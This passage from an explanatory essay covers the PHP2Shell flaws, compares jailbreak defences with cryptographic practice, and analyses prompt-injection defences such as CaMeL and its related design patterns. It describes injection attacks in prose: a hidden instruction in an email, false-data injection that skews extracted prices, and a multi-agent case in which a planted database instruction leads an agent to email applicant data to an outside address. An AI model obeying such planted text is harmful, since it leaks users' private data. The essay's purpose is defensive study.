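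*php2shell* (2026), by the security firm Calif, describes how the firm found the flaws. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found a serious flaw in what PHP does when a request hits its memory limit. In 2020 someone reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files after running out of memory, a bug that seemed harmless. Auditors found the same problem in 2024, but nobody showed that an attacker could use it, and the developers left it unfixed. Calif started its own audit at the end of July 2026, asked questions that followed from Esser's findings, and had its first result within days.

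The 2024 audit was serious but small for such important software. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes two months of work and a scope limited by the budget. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that the developers couldn't agree on a fix, partly because every option risked breaking other people's software. So the flaw that eventually broke PHP's apparently clean record had already been noticed twice, and an assessor who counted only successful attacks would have missed both sightings.

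AI models contributed to this sudden rise in exposure. Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that a team at Google's Wiz independently found the flaws a few weeks later with Google and OpenAI models. But Calif used only publicly available models and thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. It also believed that every major lab had already audited PHP with AI. If Calif was right, those audits were weak tests for this kind of flaw, despite using strong tools.

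PHP's own automated tests were weaker still. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) asked why more than 20,000 test files and a fuzzer (a program that feeds software random input) had missed the problem. One of the two flaws leaves behind a reference to memory that PHP has already released, which does no harm until the next request arrives. The fuzzer started afresh after each request, so it could not have found this flaw however long it ran, and its running time was no evidence that the flaw was absent.

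Bergmann then formulated a general rule for PHP and built a tool to check it: nothing that outlives a request may point into that request's memory. The tool led him to another flaw, which PHP fixed on 19 November. Like the first two, it was rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported one more. After a decade with no known break of this type, PHP had several within five weeks because researchers now knew what to look for.

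The first break also came earlier than the public record showed. According to Whittaker, Amazon saw some exploitation before the developers disclosed the flaws, so a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

### How jailbreak defences compare

| Condition | AES | SIKE | Jailbreak defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is fixed and public | Yes, unchanged since 2001 | Mostly, with a public design from 2011 | No. Companies change them every few months and keep many details private |
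| Everyone agrees what counts as a break | Yes, any method cheaper than trying every key | Yes | No. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are developing is a draft |
| Many skilled attackers have a reason to try | Yes, for more than 25 years | Partly, a smaller group of specialists | Partly. Bounties and contests attract them, often for days or weeks per version |
| Failures become known | Usually, unless an intelligence agency finds one | Yes | Often not, because publishing a jailbreak helps companies to block it |
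| Partial attacks show the margin shrinking | Yes, seven rounds out of ten | Only against variants | Sometimes. Testers can measure time or attempts per break, but collapse can be sudden |

Jailbreak defences do best on the supply of skilled attackers and worst on having a fixed target. Companies could improve on most rows, for instance by keeping one unchanged version open to public attack and publishing near misses as well as successful attacks.

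Developers of jailbreak defences can't simply copy cryptographers' openness about design. A cipher's design can be public because its security depends on a separate secret key, which the owner can quickly replace if it leaks. The key also gives the legitimate user something the attacker lacks. With a jailbreak defence, an honest chemistry student and a would-be poisoner type into the same text box, and the defence has to distinguish them by what they write. Publishing its design helps the attacker directly, as full knowledge of MELON's design helped the researchers who broke it in 2025.

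An owner who keeps a defence's design secret can still show it to trusted outsiders, and can test the defence on the assumption that attackers will eventually learn the design too. Kerckhoffs warned against depending on a secret design, and a defence that has survived only because of that secrecy may fail once attackers learn how it works.

### Defences that don't depend on a record

A few defences against prompt injection rely on an argument that their structure makes certain attacks impossible, rather than on a record of surviving attacks. An assistant with no means of sending email, for instance, cannot be tricked into sending one. The output filter that held in a 2026 test is a simple defence of this kind, and CaMeL is the best known of the more ambitious ones.

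Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work of an AI agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the arrangement:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program that lists the actions to take and their order.
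2. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages. It can pull out a date or write a summary, but it has no tools and cannot change the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the data against a security policy, which might forbid sending private files to a stranger.

Suppose a user asks for the price in a plumber's email to be added to a household budget. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the price, and enters it in a spreadsheet. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, it may well fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that forwards anything, so the statements aren't sent.

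Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a new one, no matter how capable the attacker is.

Age therefore matters much less for a defence of this kind, because a correct CaMeL system gives the same protection on its first day as in its tenth year. Its owner still needs to know whether the assumptions behind the guarantee are true, and a record can help with that. The software that runs the program might have bugs, as PHP did. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove where information can flow. If experts searched that software for years without finding bugs, that would be good evidence that it is sound.

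CaMeL belongs to a family of similar designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on the principle that once it has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it contains untrusted text | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
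| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't use them either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
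| Dual model | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute (used by CaMeL) | The planning model writes a complete program in advance | Corrupt the information that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's own wording once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence that first step |

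Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on current language models. They note that computer vision researchers have worked on adversarial images for over a decade without solving the problem. Taleb's reasoning would suggest that a weakness this old will last a good while longer.

### What the guarantee costs and leaves open

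An agent that must plan before it reads untrusted text cannot do every task. A request such as "do whatever my landlord's letter asks" is hard to plan for because the actions depend on the letter's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The drop in task completion can be much larger on other tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study from November, generated new test cases after finding that no attack in a selection of older cases worked on a recent model, with or without a defence. In the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90%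 of tasks. The percentages fit a set of 40 cases, which would mean one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, too few to show which defence blocks more attacks.

PromptArmor's 7.5% comes from one model judging one set of attacks, and twelve earlier defences with excellent results of that kind did badly once attackers adapted. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they try to add an action to the plan. Many companies would still choose PromptArmor on the reported numbers, and for a low-risk product they might be right.

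Other kinds of attack can still get through. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. In the plumber example, the email might contain text formatted to look like the end of one message and the start of another, causing the quarantined model to extract the wrong price. The program then runs as planned but enters the wrong price.

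These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents and 25.0% against CaMeL without security policies. Adding policies that follow data from step to step lowered the success rate only to 23.1%. A strict version that also tracked indirect influence lowered it to zero. For example, a program might pay an invoice if an email says the work is finished. The attacker's words never enter the payment, but they determine whether it happens. According to the study, precise policies could fully prevent such attacks, but writing a complete set for real situations is much harder.

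Guarantees can also fail when systems are combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handles messages. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as instructions from its user, so it emailed the data to the outside address.

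Each agent had kept to its own plan, so each guarantee held, but the system as a whole leaked the data. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Anyone who relied on that low second figure would have missed a hole that an attacker could target. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the hole by giving agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data, which brought the rate to 0.0%. The agents then completed fewer tasks, though the drop was smaller with more capable models.

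A claim based on design can therefore fail as abruptly as SIKE did if someone finds an assumption that doesn't hold. It still has an advantage over a survival record, because engineers can list its assumptions and check each one before anyone attacks.

### Why this does little against jailbreaks

CaMeL trusts the user and isolates data from every other source. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the harmful request arrives through the trusted channel and the planning model treats it as a legitimate instruction. A jailbreaker also usually wants the text of an answer, and rules about which actions an agent may take don't stop a model from writing it.

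Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their patterns still allow attacks in the user's own prompt. Context minimisation helps in some cases. For example, if a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system can turn the request into a search for current offers and delete the customer's message before writing a reply.

The action selector can go further by restricting what a chatbot can do. The publisher whose chatbot gave away the ending of a detective novel could replace it with one that can only send a sample chapter, a delivery date or a link to the shop. No trick could make the new chatbot reveal the murderer's name, but readers would be unable to discuss the book with it.

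This works for a shop or a help desk, where the owner can list the useful answers in advance. A general assistant is valuable because it can give answers nobody has listed, and the same chemistry lesson may be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. Its owner can block its access to email and bank accounts, but deciding whether it should answer a given question still takes judgement. The models and classifiers used for this come with no proof to check, so the owner has to rely on their record against attacks.
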